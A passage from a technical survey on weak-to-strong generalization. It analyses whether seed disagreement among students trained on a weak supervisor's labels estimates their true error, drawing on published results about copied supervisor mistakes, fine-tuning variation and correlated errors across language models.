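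Even if the assumptions held, misfit would only bound the improvement. To estimate the student's error, one would still need to know the supervisor's.

### Correction in 2025 and 2026

More recent theory distinguishes between errors that students filter out and errors that they keep. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear models and finds that a student inherits its supervisor's error one for one in the part of the problem that it learns, but suppresses it elsewhere. In the model that Yao and colleagues study, the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth levels off at

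$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ is the amount of random noise in them, $\mu$ is how strongly training pulls the student toward the truth, and $\phi$ is how far the supervisor's systematic errors can pull it away. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second. If real students behave this way, the errors that remain after careful training will often be systematic, and other students of the same supervisor could learn them too.

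One practical response is to remove doubtful labels before training. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to supervise a 70-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on all of the supervisor's answers gave a PGR of 7 percent. They then had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems on which its answers were consistent enough, which raised the PGR to 99 percent. Finally, they had the student answer the discarded problems and added its most consistent answers to the training data. The PGR rose to 120 percent, which means this student was more accurate than the one trained on correct solutions.

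These increases look larger than they are. The accuracies were 75.2, 80.3 and 81.5 percent, and the figures imply a whole gap of only about 5.6 points, so each point of accuracy added 18 points of PGR. Filtering also made the training data easier, because the supervisor is more consistent on easy problems. Overly strict filtering made students worse. The filter also misses any mistake that the supervisor makes in all ten attempts, which is the kind a student can learn most easily.

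The training methods that AI agents invented for Wen and colleagues in 2026 tend to use the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One method compares each weak label with an answer extracted from the student's internal activity and gives the example very little weight if the two conflict. Wen and colleagues took two methods developed on chat preferences and tested them on checking mathematics and code. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the untrained student's answers it relied on were much less accurate. When they adapted one of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise.

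## What disagreement measures when every student has the same weak labels

If all the students learn from one supervisor's labels, the 2021 calibration argument links their disagreement to how often they differ from the supervisor, not to how often they are wrong. The two rates are equal only if students copy as many of the supervisor's mistakes as they correct. If they copy more than they correct, disagreement can be well below their error rate even when all the argument's assumptions hold.

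### The equality with weak labels

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues applies to any source of questions and labels, and its proof does not assume that the labels are correct. So we can replace the correct answer $y$ with the supervisor's answer $W$. None of the papers discussed so far makes this substitution, but it needs no new mathematics.

Students are calibrated to the supervisor if, among all pairs of a question and an answer with vote share $q$, the supervisor gives that answer in a fraction $q$ of them. The same proof then gives

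$$\text{expected seed disagreement} = \text{expected student-supervisor disagreement},$$

where student-supervisor disagreement is the share of held-out questions on which a student's answer differs from the supervisor's.

When students are trained on the same weak labels, a student differs from the supervisor, on average, as often as it differs from another student. In Kirsch and Gal's terms, the vote shares predict how often a student will differ from the supervisor, not how often the student will be wrong. That prediction can be accurate even if the students and the supervisor make the same serious mistakes.

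Someone who has the supervisor doesn't need the equality to estimate student-supervisor disagreement, because they can run the supervisor on the held-out questions and compare its answers with a single student's. They can also check calibration to the supervisor without knowing any correct answers, which they can't do for the original condition. But passing this check only means that the vote shares predict the supervisor's answers well.

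### The gap between differing from the supervisor and being wrong

Let $e$ be the supervisor's error on held-out questions, $b$ the students' copying rate and $c$ their correction rate, both averaged over seeds. Where the supervisor is right, a student that differs from it is wrong, and a student that agrees with it is right. Where the supervisor is wrong, a student differs from it with probability $1-b$ and is wrong with probability $1-c$. The two rates therefore differ only on the supervisor's mistakes:

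$$\text{student error} - \text{student-supervisor disagreement} = e\,[(1-c)-(1-b)] = e(b-c).$$

This holds whether or not the students are calibrated. If the supervisor is wrong on 20 percent of two-answer questions and students copy 80 percent of those mistakes, their error exceeds their disagreement with the supervisor by $0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.2)$, or 12 percentage points. If they copy only 30 percent, their error is 8 points lower than their disagreement with the supervisor. With more than two possible answers, a student can also replace one wrong answer with another, so $b$ and $c$ may add up to less than 1.

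Writing $d$ for seed disagreement and $s$ for student-supervisor disagreement, we get

$$\text{student error} = d + (s - d) + e(b - c).$$

The middle term is zero if the students are calibrated to the supervisor, and a user can measure it whether or not they are. The last term depends on which of the supervisor's answers are wrong.

The results of Goel and colleagues suggest how large the last term could be. Their students were wrong on 17.5 percent of the questions. The students could have differed from their supervisors on as few as 3.3 percent if they kept every right answer, or on 17.5 percent if they corrected half of the supervisors' mistakes. Seed disagreement among students calibrated to such a supervisor could therefore be anywhere in this range for the same true error.

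Students probably often copy more of the supervisor's errors than they correct. By the formula above, $b$ is smaller than $c$ exactly when a student agrees with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw this in only a handful of settings.

A user who knows the supervisor's error rate on the kind of question the student is answering can at least put limits on the student's error. If the student differs from the supervisor on a share $s$ of the questions, its error is at most $s$ lower, if every difference is a correction, and at most $s$ higher, if every difference is a new mistake. With a supervisor error of 20 percent and $s = 7$ percent, the student's error lies between 13 and 27 percent. Seed disagreement alone can't provide that upper limit.

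Differing from the supervisor can therefore be a good or a bad sign. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats it as a good sign when choosing between students. On Lipop, a dataset of molecules, the paper subtracts each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picks the student with the smallest result, who also had the smallest true error. The paper also considers supervisors with better representations of the data than their students. These supervisors' labels are nearly correct, so a student's misfit roughly measures how much accuracy it has lost.

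A bound by Li and Cai applies to numerical predictions by a student that finds the best fit to the labels among the linear functions available to it. Such a student is guaranteed to beat its supervisor if the misfit is more than four times the lowest squared error it could reach with correct labels. Using the bound requires an outside estimate of that lowest error, and the bound does not give the size of the student's remaining error.

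### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a supervisor answers 100 two-answer questions and gets 20 wrong. The table divides the questions into four groups and gives each group's contribution to the three rates, in percentage points.

| Questions | Supervisor | Seeds that err | Student error | Seed disagreement | Student-supervisor disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
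| 10 | Right | 30% | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 12 | Wrong | All | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Wrong | Half | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 wrong | | 19 | 8.2 | 7 |

The students' error is 19 percent, barely lower than the supervisor's, but they disagree with each other on only 8.2 percent of the questions. They copy all of the supervisor's mistakes in the third group and half of those in the fourth, which is 16 of 20, so the copying rate is 0.8. The formula then puts their error 12 points above their disagreement with the supervisor, which is 7 percent, and $7 + 12 = 19$.

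Seed disagreement is also 1.2 points higher than student-supervisor disagreement. On the 10 questions in the second group, 70 percent of seeds give the supervisor's answer. Calibration would require the supervisor's answer to match the majority's on 7 of these questions, but it matches on all 10.

A user who compared the vote shares with the supervisor's answers would see little wrong. The calibration error (CACE) is 0.06 relative to the supervisor's answers, about the same as Jiang and colleagues measured for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, but 0.30 relative to the correct answers. Most of the difference comes from the third group, where every student gives the same wrong answer.

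Now suppose the supervisor had been right about those 12 questions and nothing else had changed. The students would have given the same answers, and both kinds of disagreement would be the same, but the students' error would be 7 percent instead of 19.

### When students are calibrated to the supervisor

Calibration to the supervisor is most plausible when the students fit its labels closely and the held-out questions come from the same source as the training questions. The original experiments met both conditions, but their training labels were correct. If the supervisor's mistakes act like noise in the student's training, findings on networks that fit noisy labels should also apply.

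Nakkiran and Bansal found in *Distributional Generalization* that such networks reproduce noise that affects only one recognizable kind of input, even when no label names that kind. If a supervisor misjudges 30 percent of sarcastic film reviews, a student that can recognize sarcasm and fits every label might make similar errors on such reviews.

Nakkiran and Bansal suggest that this may even hold for individual images. If 20 percent of the dogs in the training data are labeled "cat", about 20 percent of freshly trained networks would call any given dog a cat. The vote shares would then match the label frequencies, as calibration to the supervisor requires. Their preliminary experiments support this. In some of them, changing only the starting weights had a similar effect to changing the training data.

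The pattern disappears when the network does not fit the noisy labels or can't distinguish the relevant inputs. When Nakkiran and Bansal mislabeled some of the cats in CIFAR-10, a ResNet with early stopping did not reproduce the noise, and neither did a fully connected network, which was too weak to separate cats from dogs. A strong student can make finer distinctions than its supervisor, so if it trained until it fit every label, it might reproduce the supervisor's mistakes in more detail than a weak student would. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but they trained their students only briefly.

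Students that all correct the same supervisor mistakes are not calibrated to the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and every student corrects the same 15 mistakes and copies the other 5. The students never disagree with each other, but they differ from the supervisor on 15 percent of the questions, and their error is 5 percent. On the 15 corrected questions, the students' answer has a vote share of 1, although the supervisor never gives it. The students are not calibrated to the correct answers either, because they all copy the same 5 mistakes. Students can therefore be much more accurate than their supervisor while their disagreement remains a poor estimate of their error.

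We can infer some of this from the two measurable rates. If the supervisor's answer to a two-answer question has vote share $w$, a student differs from it with probability $1-w$, and two students differ from each other with probability $2w(1-w)$. The first rate exceeds the second by $(1-w)(1-2w)$, which is never more than 1 and is positive only when $w < 0.5$, meaning that a majority of seeds overrule the supervisor. So if students differ from the supervisor on 15 percent of the questions and from each other on 6 percent, a majority must overrule the supervisor on at least 9 percent. The two rates don't show whether the majority is right on those questions.

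Calibration to the correct answers also depends on the supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's calibration error and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. These results concern one student's probabilities, but they may also bear on vote shares, because a new seed changes neither the weak model nor the objective.

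### Five ways of responding to the same number of mistakes

How well disagreement estimates error depends on what students do with the supervisor's mistakes. In each row of the next table, the supervisor is wrong on 20 percent of two-answer questions. In the first three rows, the students make no mistakes of their own. In the last two, the wrong labels are random and the students memorize them during training, so they get 20 percent of new questions wrong.

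| What the students do | Copying rate | Student-supervisor disagreement | Seed disagreement | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seeds copy every mistake | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Half the seeds copy each mistake | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All seeds correct every mistake | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Seeds memorize noise and err independently | 20% | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| Seeds memorize noise and err on the same questions | 20% | 32% | 0% | 20% |

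The first row is the worst case for seed disagreement. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives an example in which the supervisor applies coarse rules and a student fits the labels perfectly by reproducing those rules. Every seed that found this solution would make the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect students in general to imitate the supervisor perfectly if they keep fitting its labels and have unlimited data. Their students came close to this with the artificial supervisor whose labels they could reproduce exactly. The students improved little on this supervisor and agreed with it far more often than it was right. They didn't agree with it every time, probably because the training data were limited and a mild penalty on large weights kept them from fitting the labels exactly.

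In the third row, the mistakes can be systematic or random. Students trained on labels from the artificial supervisor that made only random mistakes became much more accurate than those labels. Students that ignored all the noise would agree and be right, so their low disagreement would correctly indicate a low error.

Real supervisors probably make both random and systematic mistakes. When Burns and colleagues combined the two, the student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random mistakes. It filtered those out and kept the systematic ones. If a supervisor mislabels 20 of 100 questions, 10 randomly and 10 systematically, students that behave this way will have a 10 percent error rate and never disagree with each other. They will also differ from the supervisor on 10 percent of the questions, which would look like independent judgment. *Trust Functions* likewise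 lists inherited systematic mistakes as one reason why weakly supervised students fall short of students trained on correct labels.

The last two rows describe students that memorize random noise. The rows differ only in whether the students err on the same questions. If each student errs on an independent random 20 percent, two students disagree on $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8$, or 32 percent. Each student also differs from the supervisor on 32 percent, so the students are exactly calibrated to the supervisor, but both rates overstate the true error of 20 percent. However, students of the same supervisor are trained on the same wrong labels. Students that worked like the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier would therefore all err on the same held-out questions and never disagree.

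Real networks that share training data fall between these two rows. Jiang and colleagues found that when the labels were correct, sharing the data reduced disagreement on CIFAR-10 only slightly.

Seed disagreement equals the true error only in the second and third rows. The error is zero in the third row. The second row requires the seeds to split evenly on every mistake, and there is no obvious reason why real students would do that.

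### Training longer

Longer training can make students agree more while they get worse. In the 100-question example, suppose that after further training 90 percent of seeds match the supervisor on each contested question, both the 10 it got right and the 8 mistakes that half the seeds had copied. The students then average 1 error on the first group and 7.2 on the second, in addition to the 12 mistakes they all copy. Their error rises from 19 to 20.2 percent, while their disagreement falls from 8.2 to about 3.2 percent. If they eventually copy the supervisor completely, their error will be 20 percent and their disagreement zero.

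Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of mistakes. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned these mistakes much faster than those of a real weak model. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

When networks eventually memorize random label errors, longer training tends to increase disagreement. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks and the Identification of Noisy Labels*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with the same randomly changed 20 percent of labels. The networks first learned mostly the correctly labeled images, in a similar order, so their agreement on the training images increased. Later they memorized the wrong labels, each at its own pace, and agreement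 fell. In other experiments with noisy labels, agreement fell whenever test accuracy did. Shwartz and colleagues also prove, for linear regression under certain assumptions, that agreement decreases when all the models overfit.

Someone who watches only disagreement during training could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Disagreement may rise because students are memorizing random errors, and it may fall because they are learning either the task or the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

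### Training for confidence or agreement

A loss that makes students more confident can also reduce disagreement without reducing error. Suppose that on the 8 questions where the seeds split evenly, the pretrained model leans toward the right answer on 4 and the wrong answer on the other 4. The confidence loss rewards each student for keeping its current answer, which could make every seed follow the pretrained model's lean. All seeds would then be right on the first 4 questions and wrong on the other 4. Seed disagreement would drop from 8.2 percent to 4.2 percent, but the students' error would still be 19 percent, and they would still differ from the supervisor on 7 percent of the questions.

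This would not happen if students trained with different seeds favored different answers from the start, because the loss would then strengthen their differences. The loss could also lower both rates if the students' early answers were mostly right.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, tried to reduce disagreement, which they call churn, because users dislike models whose answers change with every retraining. Their networks learned from correct labels. They proved that two networks are less likely to disagree on a question if both are more confident or if their probabilities are closer together, and they tested a training method based on each condition.

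Rewarding confidence had little effect. On CIFAR-100, one version reduced disagreement from 26.8 to 25.6 percent while the error stayed at about 26.7 percent, but it had no such benefit on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It also made the individual networks' probabilities less calibrated on all three datasets. This method resembles the confidence loss, but it penalizes spread-out probabilities instead of using the network's own rounded answer as a label.

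The second method trains two networks together and penalizes differences between their predicted probabilities. The user then keeps only one network. The table compares this method with standard training, using networks from separate runs to measure disagreement.

| Dataset | Error, standard | Disagreement, standard | Error, joint training | Disagreement, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
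| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 23.4% | 17.7% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 23.3% | 11.5% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 38.4% | 21.7% |

Joint training reduced both disagreement and error on every dataset, but it reduced disagreement much more. On ImageNet, disagreement fell by about a quarter of its former value and error by only 3 percent. With standard training, disagreement was close to the error on the three smaller datasets but well below it on ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

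A developer who chose a training method for its low disagreement would therefore tend to favor methods that make disagreement a less reliable estimate of error. Nothing in the table suggests that weak labels would prevent this, and the mistakes students copy from those labels would further widen the gap between disagreement and error.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained several strong students on the same weak labels and compared their disagreement with their true error. In the closest one, Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall (*United We Stand*, 2023) trained groups of five networks on the same noisy labels, varying the starting weights and the order of the examples. For each wrong answer on the test set, they counted how many of the five networks gave it.

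In many of the settings tested, most wrong answers were each given by only one or two of the five networks. So although the networks learned from the same wrong labels, they did not make all the same mistakes on new questions. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, more of the mistakes were shared by a majority of the networks. The networks agreed much more on correct answers than on wrong ones.

These results are encouraging for disagreement as a warning sign, but Stern and colleagues created the label mistakes themselves instead of taking them from a weak model. They changed a random selection of labels, either to any other class or to one fixed alternative for each class. Even with a fixed alternative, nothing about a photograph determined whether its label was wrong, so a network could memorize the wrong labels but couldn't learn a rule that predicts which photographs have them. A weak supervisor's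 mistakes may follow such a rule, and every student could then learn it and make the same mistakes on new questions. Stern and colleagues also used datasets with real labeling mistakes, including one of animals that people easily confuse, but there they tested a way of combining the networks' answers.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could reuse the setup of earlier weak-to-strong experiments. Researchers would train a supervisor of about half a billion parameters on correct answers, have it label a new set of questions once, and train 20 students of about 8 billion parameters on those labels. Only the order of the questions, the starting values of the added weights and the dropout pattern would vary between students. Each student would answer 5,000 held-out questions for which the researchers had both the supervisor's answers and the correct ones.

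One could use these answers to calculate seed disagreement, student-supervisor disagreement, true error, and the copying and correction rates. Comparing seed disagreement with student-supervisor disagreement would test whether the two are equal when the labels are weak, and comparing seed disagreement with true error would test whether disagreement estimates the error. If the supervisor is wrong on 20 percent of the questions, copying could be measured on 1,000 mistakes. The standard error of one student's copying rate due to the random choice of questions would then be at most 1.6 percentage points.

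Averages over all 190 pairs would be more informative than the calibration error, which is far too high when computed from few copies. One should also record how many students gave the supervisor's wrong answer to each question. An average copying rate of 50 percent could mean that the students split evenly on every mistake or that they all copied the same half of the mistakes, and disagreement would reveal the mistakes only in the first case.

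The experiment would need two control groups of 20 students each. One would train on correct answers to the same questions, and the other on labels with as many errors as the supervisor made, but placed at random. Saving every student at several points in training, with and without the confidence loss, would show whether disagreement and error move in opposite directions.

The control students, which are trained on correct labels, matter most for interpreting the result, because even with correct labels the disagreement between fine-tuned copies can be far lower than their error, as it was on BoolQ. If the control students showed a similar gap, the supervisor's mistakes could not fully explain it. Part of the cause would be that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model vary too little.

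## 2024 to 2026: how much fine-tuned copies of one model differ

Even when trained on correct labels, the RoBERTa-large copies in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* disagreed only about a third as often as they erred on BoolQ. One likely reason is that fine-tuning (training a pretrained model further on a particular task) is usually brief and changes the weights only slightly. The copies therefore keep much of what they had in common at the start, possibly including a tendency to make the same mistakes.

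### How much of the random start survives

The simplest kind of fine-tuning freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new output layer, which is a linear function of the model's features. Jordan found that retraining a regularized linear classifier gives practically the same model every time. Copies of such a layer differ mainly because training stops before they reach this common solution.

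We can calculate how much they differ if training uses gradient descent on the squared error. Take one of the main directions in which the features vary, and let $\delta_0$ be the difference between two copies' starting weights along it. Let $\eta$ be the size of the training steps and $\lambda$ a measure of how strongly the training examples vary in that direction. Each step multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $n$ steps it is

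$$\delta_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n \, \delta_0.$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, 100 steps shrink the difference to 37 percent of its original size. If the training examples hardly vary in that direction and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001, the same 100 steps leave 99 percent of it. The remaining difference has little effect on questions like those in the training set, but new questions may vary more in that direction, and the copies will then disagree on them more often.

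Copies that start from the same output weights and differ only in the order of their training examples have $\delta_0 = 0$. They diverge only because of the noise from seeing different examples at each step, and small training steps keep that noise small.

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025) similarly treats each trained classifier as a mixture of a random starting point and the best possible classifier, and proves that agreement-on-the-line can arise in such models.

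If the disagreement comes from the random starting weights, its size depends partly on choices the researcher makes. Larger starting weights or stopping training earlier would leave more of the random start in each copy and so raise disagreement. There is no obvious reason why the amount of disagreement should match the error rate.

### Output layer, data order and data subset

Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested which random choices make fine-tuned copies differ enough for that method to work. They varied one choice at a time:

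- the starting weights of the output layer
- the order of the training examples
- the training data, by giving each copy its own random 10 percent

Some copies were trained longer than others to get a range of accuracies. The models included CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images, and the small language models GPT-2 Medium, OPT-125M and BERT. All the copies were fine-tuned on correct labels.

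The table shows the size of the error in estimated performance on new data, as a percentage of the true value. For example, if the true accuracy is 50 percent, an estimate of 57 percent has an error of 14 percent. For questions about passages, performance is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Weights trained | New data | Random output layer | Data order | Data subset |
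|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Output layer | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| CLIP | All | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 29.4 | 70.0 | 33.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | All | Questions on Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium | All | Questions on Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| BERT | All | Questions on Amazon reviews | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| OPT-125M | All | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
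| OPT-125M | Output layer | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 5.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Output layer | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Random output layers gave the best estimates in every row but the last. Copies that differed only in data order or data subset tended to agree almost as often on the new data as on the familiar data, even though their accuracy fell.

This can make the method overestimate accuracy. Suppose two copies are each right on 85 percent of the familiar questions and agree on 95 percent. On the new questions, each is right on 70 percent, but they still agree on 94 percent. With a slope of 1, the method takes the 10-point gap between agreement and accuracy on the familiar questions, subtracts it from 94, and estimates an accuracy of 84 percent, which is 14 points too high.

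Pretraining and light fine-tuning seem to be responsible. All three sources of variation worked when Saxena and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch for up to 200 passes through CIFAR-10. The choice of source mattered less when they fine-tuned all of a language model's weights than when they trained only CLIP's output layer. It also mattered little when GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking a span in the passage, which they attribute to the much larger number of possible answers.

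Data subsets gave poor results even though copies trained on separate data disagreed the most in the 2021 experiments. Those experiments compared disagreement with error on familiar data, whereas agreement-on-the-line depends on how much agreement falls from familiar to new data. Copies can disagree often on both without agreement falling enough.

This is a problem for students like those of Burns and colleagues, whose output layer on the language tasks starts from the same weights for every seed. Most of the variation between them would come from the order of the examples, and varying that order gave some of the worst estimates in the table. Researchers who want to estimate error from seed disagreement should probably give each student a new random output layer, though this could affect the students' accuracy.

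Saxena and colleagues also tried using agreement as the estimate of accuracy. For CLIP with random output layers, the error was 17 percent on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the training data, and 141 percent on satellite images. Corrected estimates were off by 2 and 14 percent, respectively. An estimate can't be more than 100 percent too low, so agreement on the satellite images must often have been more than twice the accuracy. The pairs could differ in training length as well as starting weights, so these figures don't measure seed disagreement alone.

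The correction works only if the agreement rates fall close to a line. They did not on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, where the corrected estimate was off by 66 percent, compared with 42 percent for uncorrected agreement.

Training many students takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict their disagreement from a single one. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2025) does something similar for language models that classify rows of a table. Its method checks one model's answers on points close to the input in the model's internal representation. If the answer is stable enough there, other fine-tuned versions will probably give it too. They could still all be wrong, so the method reduces the compute needed to measure disagreement but doesn't make disagreement more informative about error.

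### Starting from different base models

Starting the students from different pretrained models varies them more drastically. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. Agreement and accuracy followed nearly the same line. For questions on Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, the corrected estimates were off by 3.6 percent, while agreement alone was off by about 26 percent. For classifying sentence pairs, agreement alone was as good as the correction or slightly better, with errors of 0.6 and 2.5 percent on the two test sets.

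Repeating the pretraining with a new seed might add less variety than one would expect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models pretrained with different seeds. The models first became more similar, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, but the smaller ones never did. Models with similar token predictions may still make different mistakes on hard questions, but the trend suggests that a new seed may add less variety when the students are large.

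Models from different companies are not fully independent either. To measure how similar they are, one has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ one would expect from independent models with the same accuracies:

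$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The measure, $\kappa$, is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. If two independent models are each right on 90 percent of a set of two-answer questions, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82 percent, of them. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or one half. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers and spreads the expected wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.

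For two copies with the same error $e$ on two-answer questions, $1 - c_{\text{exp}}$ is $2e(1-e)$ and the observed agreement is $1-d$, where $d$ is their disagreement. Rearranging gives

$$d = 2e(1-e)(1-\kappa).$$

For disagreement to equal error, $\kappa$ has to be $1 - \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$, which is slightly below one half when the error is small. That is about 0.41 at the error rate of the BoolQ copies, but their answers give about 0.79, so by this measure the copies were much too similar for disagreement to equal error.

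Goel and colleagues calculated the probability version of $\kappa$ for 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. $\kappa$ was 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.17 between the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar instruction data. If so, shared fine-tuning data make these models more alike, as happens with students of one supervisor.

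These values are not directly comparable with the 0.79 for BoolQ, because the probability version gives lower scores to models that spread probability across answers. Two identical models that always assigned 50 percent to each of two answers would score 0.

The same work measured how much fine-tuned copies differ in a weak-to-strong setup, which is rarely done. Training the models on correct labels for a different random half of the data changed 10 to 11 percent of their answers. This disagreement was below the average error of both the strong models trained on correct labels (13.7 percent) and the weak models (20.8 percent), though not by as much as on BoolQ. Strong models trained on the same weak labels would share their training questions, which could reduce disagreement further.

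### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It uses two public leaderboards, which test many models on the same multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
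| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine.

Sharing wrong answers lowers disagreement. Let $B$ be the share of questions that both models get wrong and $s$ the fraction of those on which they give the same answer. If each model has error $e$, their disagreement is

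$$d = 2e - (1+s)B.$$

Suppose two models are each wrong on 30 percent of the questions and both wrong on 20 percent. If they gave the same wrong answer on one third of the questions both got wrong, which is HELM's chance rate, they would disagree on 33 percent of all questions. At the observed average of 60 percent, they would disagree on 28 percent, with the same error rates. On two-answer questions $s$ is always 1, so only $B$ can vary for the language tasks in the weak-to-strong experiments.

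In a regression on pairs of models from Hugging Face, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture did so 7.6 points more often. After controlling for these features, two models that were each one standard deviation above average accuracy still shared wrong answers more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and about 13 points on HELM.

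Different names are weak evidence that two models are independent. On HELM, Google's Text-Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two.

### Shared labels, shared pretraining and hard questions

Students of one supervisor may make the same mistake for three reasons. They may have learned it from the supervisor's labels, or it may come from the pretrained model they all started from. The question may also be so misleading or incomplete that almost any model would get it wrong. Only the first cause is specific to weak supervision.

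Weak-to-strong results help separate the effect of the labels from the other two. Goel and colleagues report average accuracies for the supervisor and the ceiling model, at least one of which was right on 89.2 percent of the questions. From these figures one can work out the size of each group in the table and roughly how much it contributes to the student's error.

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of questions | Student's error rate in the group | Contribution to student error |
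|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 2.8% | 2.1 points |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 28.1% | 2.8 points |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 57.8% | 1.7 points |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 87.8% | 9.5 points |

The contributions add up to 16.1 points instead of the reported 17.5, probably because the error rates are averages over datasets in which the groups have different sizes.

Almost 60 percent of the student's error falls on questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling model got wrong. The strong model also missed these questions after training on correct labels, so the supervisor's labels aren't needed to explain the mistakes, though they may have contributed. A ceiling model trained with another seed might have got some of these questions right. Only 2.8 points of the student's error come from questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, where the supervisor's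 labels are the most likely cause.

The table also shows that the supervisor got 20.8 percent of questions wrong and that the student repeated its mistake on 12.3 percent, for an estimated copying rate of about 59 percent. The student differed from the supervisor on about 12 percent of all questions. If students with different seeds were calibrated to the supervisor, they would also disagree with each other on about 12 percent, 4 points less than their error rate. This suggests that in a typical case copying makes seed disagreement too low as an estimate of error, but not disastrously. The shortfall would be larger if the students varied too little to be calibrated to the supervisor.

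The labels had a stronger effect on the questions the student trained on. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student repeated the supervisor's mistake about 44 percent of the time on those questions, compared with 28 percent on new ones.

It is harder to tell whether models make the same mistakes because they share pretraining or because the questions are hard. Saxena and colleagues come closest to separating these causes for copies of one model. They compared different sources of variation on the same questions with correct labels, so neither wrong labels nor harder questions can explain why copies with random output layers behaved differently from copies that saw the data in a different order. But this does not show how many of the copies' shared mistakes come from pretraining.

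Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explain why more accurate models from different developers are more similar. They grouped questions by how many models answered correctly and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest. However, a question that many models get wrong because of similar pretraining also counts as hard, so the check can't fully separate difficulty from similar pretraining. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty either. The effects they found for company and architecture suggest that shared development plays a role, which could include fine-tuning data as well as pretraining.

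*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) removes the effect of question difficulty by using questions with no right answer. Models are given random strings of characters and must choose one of several options. Correlations between different models' choices were as high as 0.35. Neither shared knowledge nor misleading questions can explain this, so the models must have similar habits, such as favoring an option because of its position. The paper attributes the correlation to similar architectures and built-in tendencies, but shared training data could also contribute.

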